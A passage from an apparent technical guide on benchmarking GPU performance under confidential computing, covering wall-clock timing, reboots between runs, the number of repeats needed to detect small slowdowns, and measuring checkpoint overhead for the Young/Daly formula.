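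The tests should use a practice model and data that contain no secrets, because some tests run without protection. Each write should use new data and count as finished only when the storage system confirms that the data is on disk. Otherwise the test may measure how fast the servers fill their memory caches.

GPU profiling is unavailable in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's guide describes the GPU's event timers as inaccurate and not recommended, so the tests should use wall-clock time. Asad and Grunseid recommend rebooting before each run, because earlier programs can leave a GPU in a slow state. One of their early tests showed a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%.

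Small differences need many repeats. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, results varied by about 2% from run to run. With a standard deviation of 2% and n runs of each setting, the standard error of the difference is

2% × √(2/n)

With five runs of each setting, the error is 1.3%, which is too large to detect a 1% slowdown. Reducing the error to 0.5% takes 32 runs of each. Alternating the two settings also helps, because a gradual change in the load on shared storage then affects both equally.

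For asynchronous writing, the effect is easier to see when saves are more frequent. An effective pause of 3.4 seconds is 0.2% of a 30-minute interval but almost 6% of a one-minute interval. The tester can train for an hour without saving, train for another hour with a save every minute, and divide the difference in training time by 60. The result is the δ in the Young/Daly formula.
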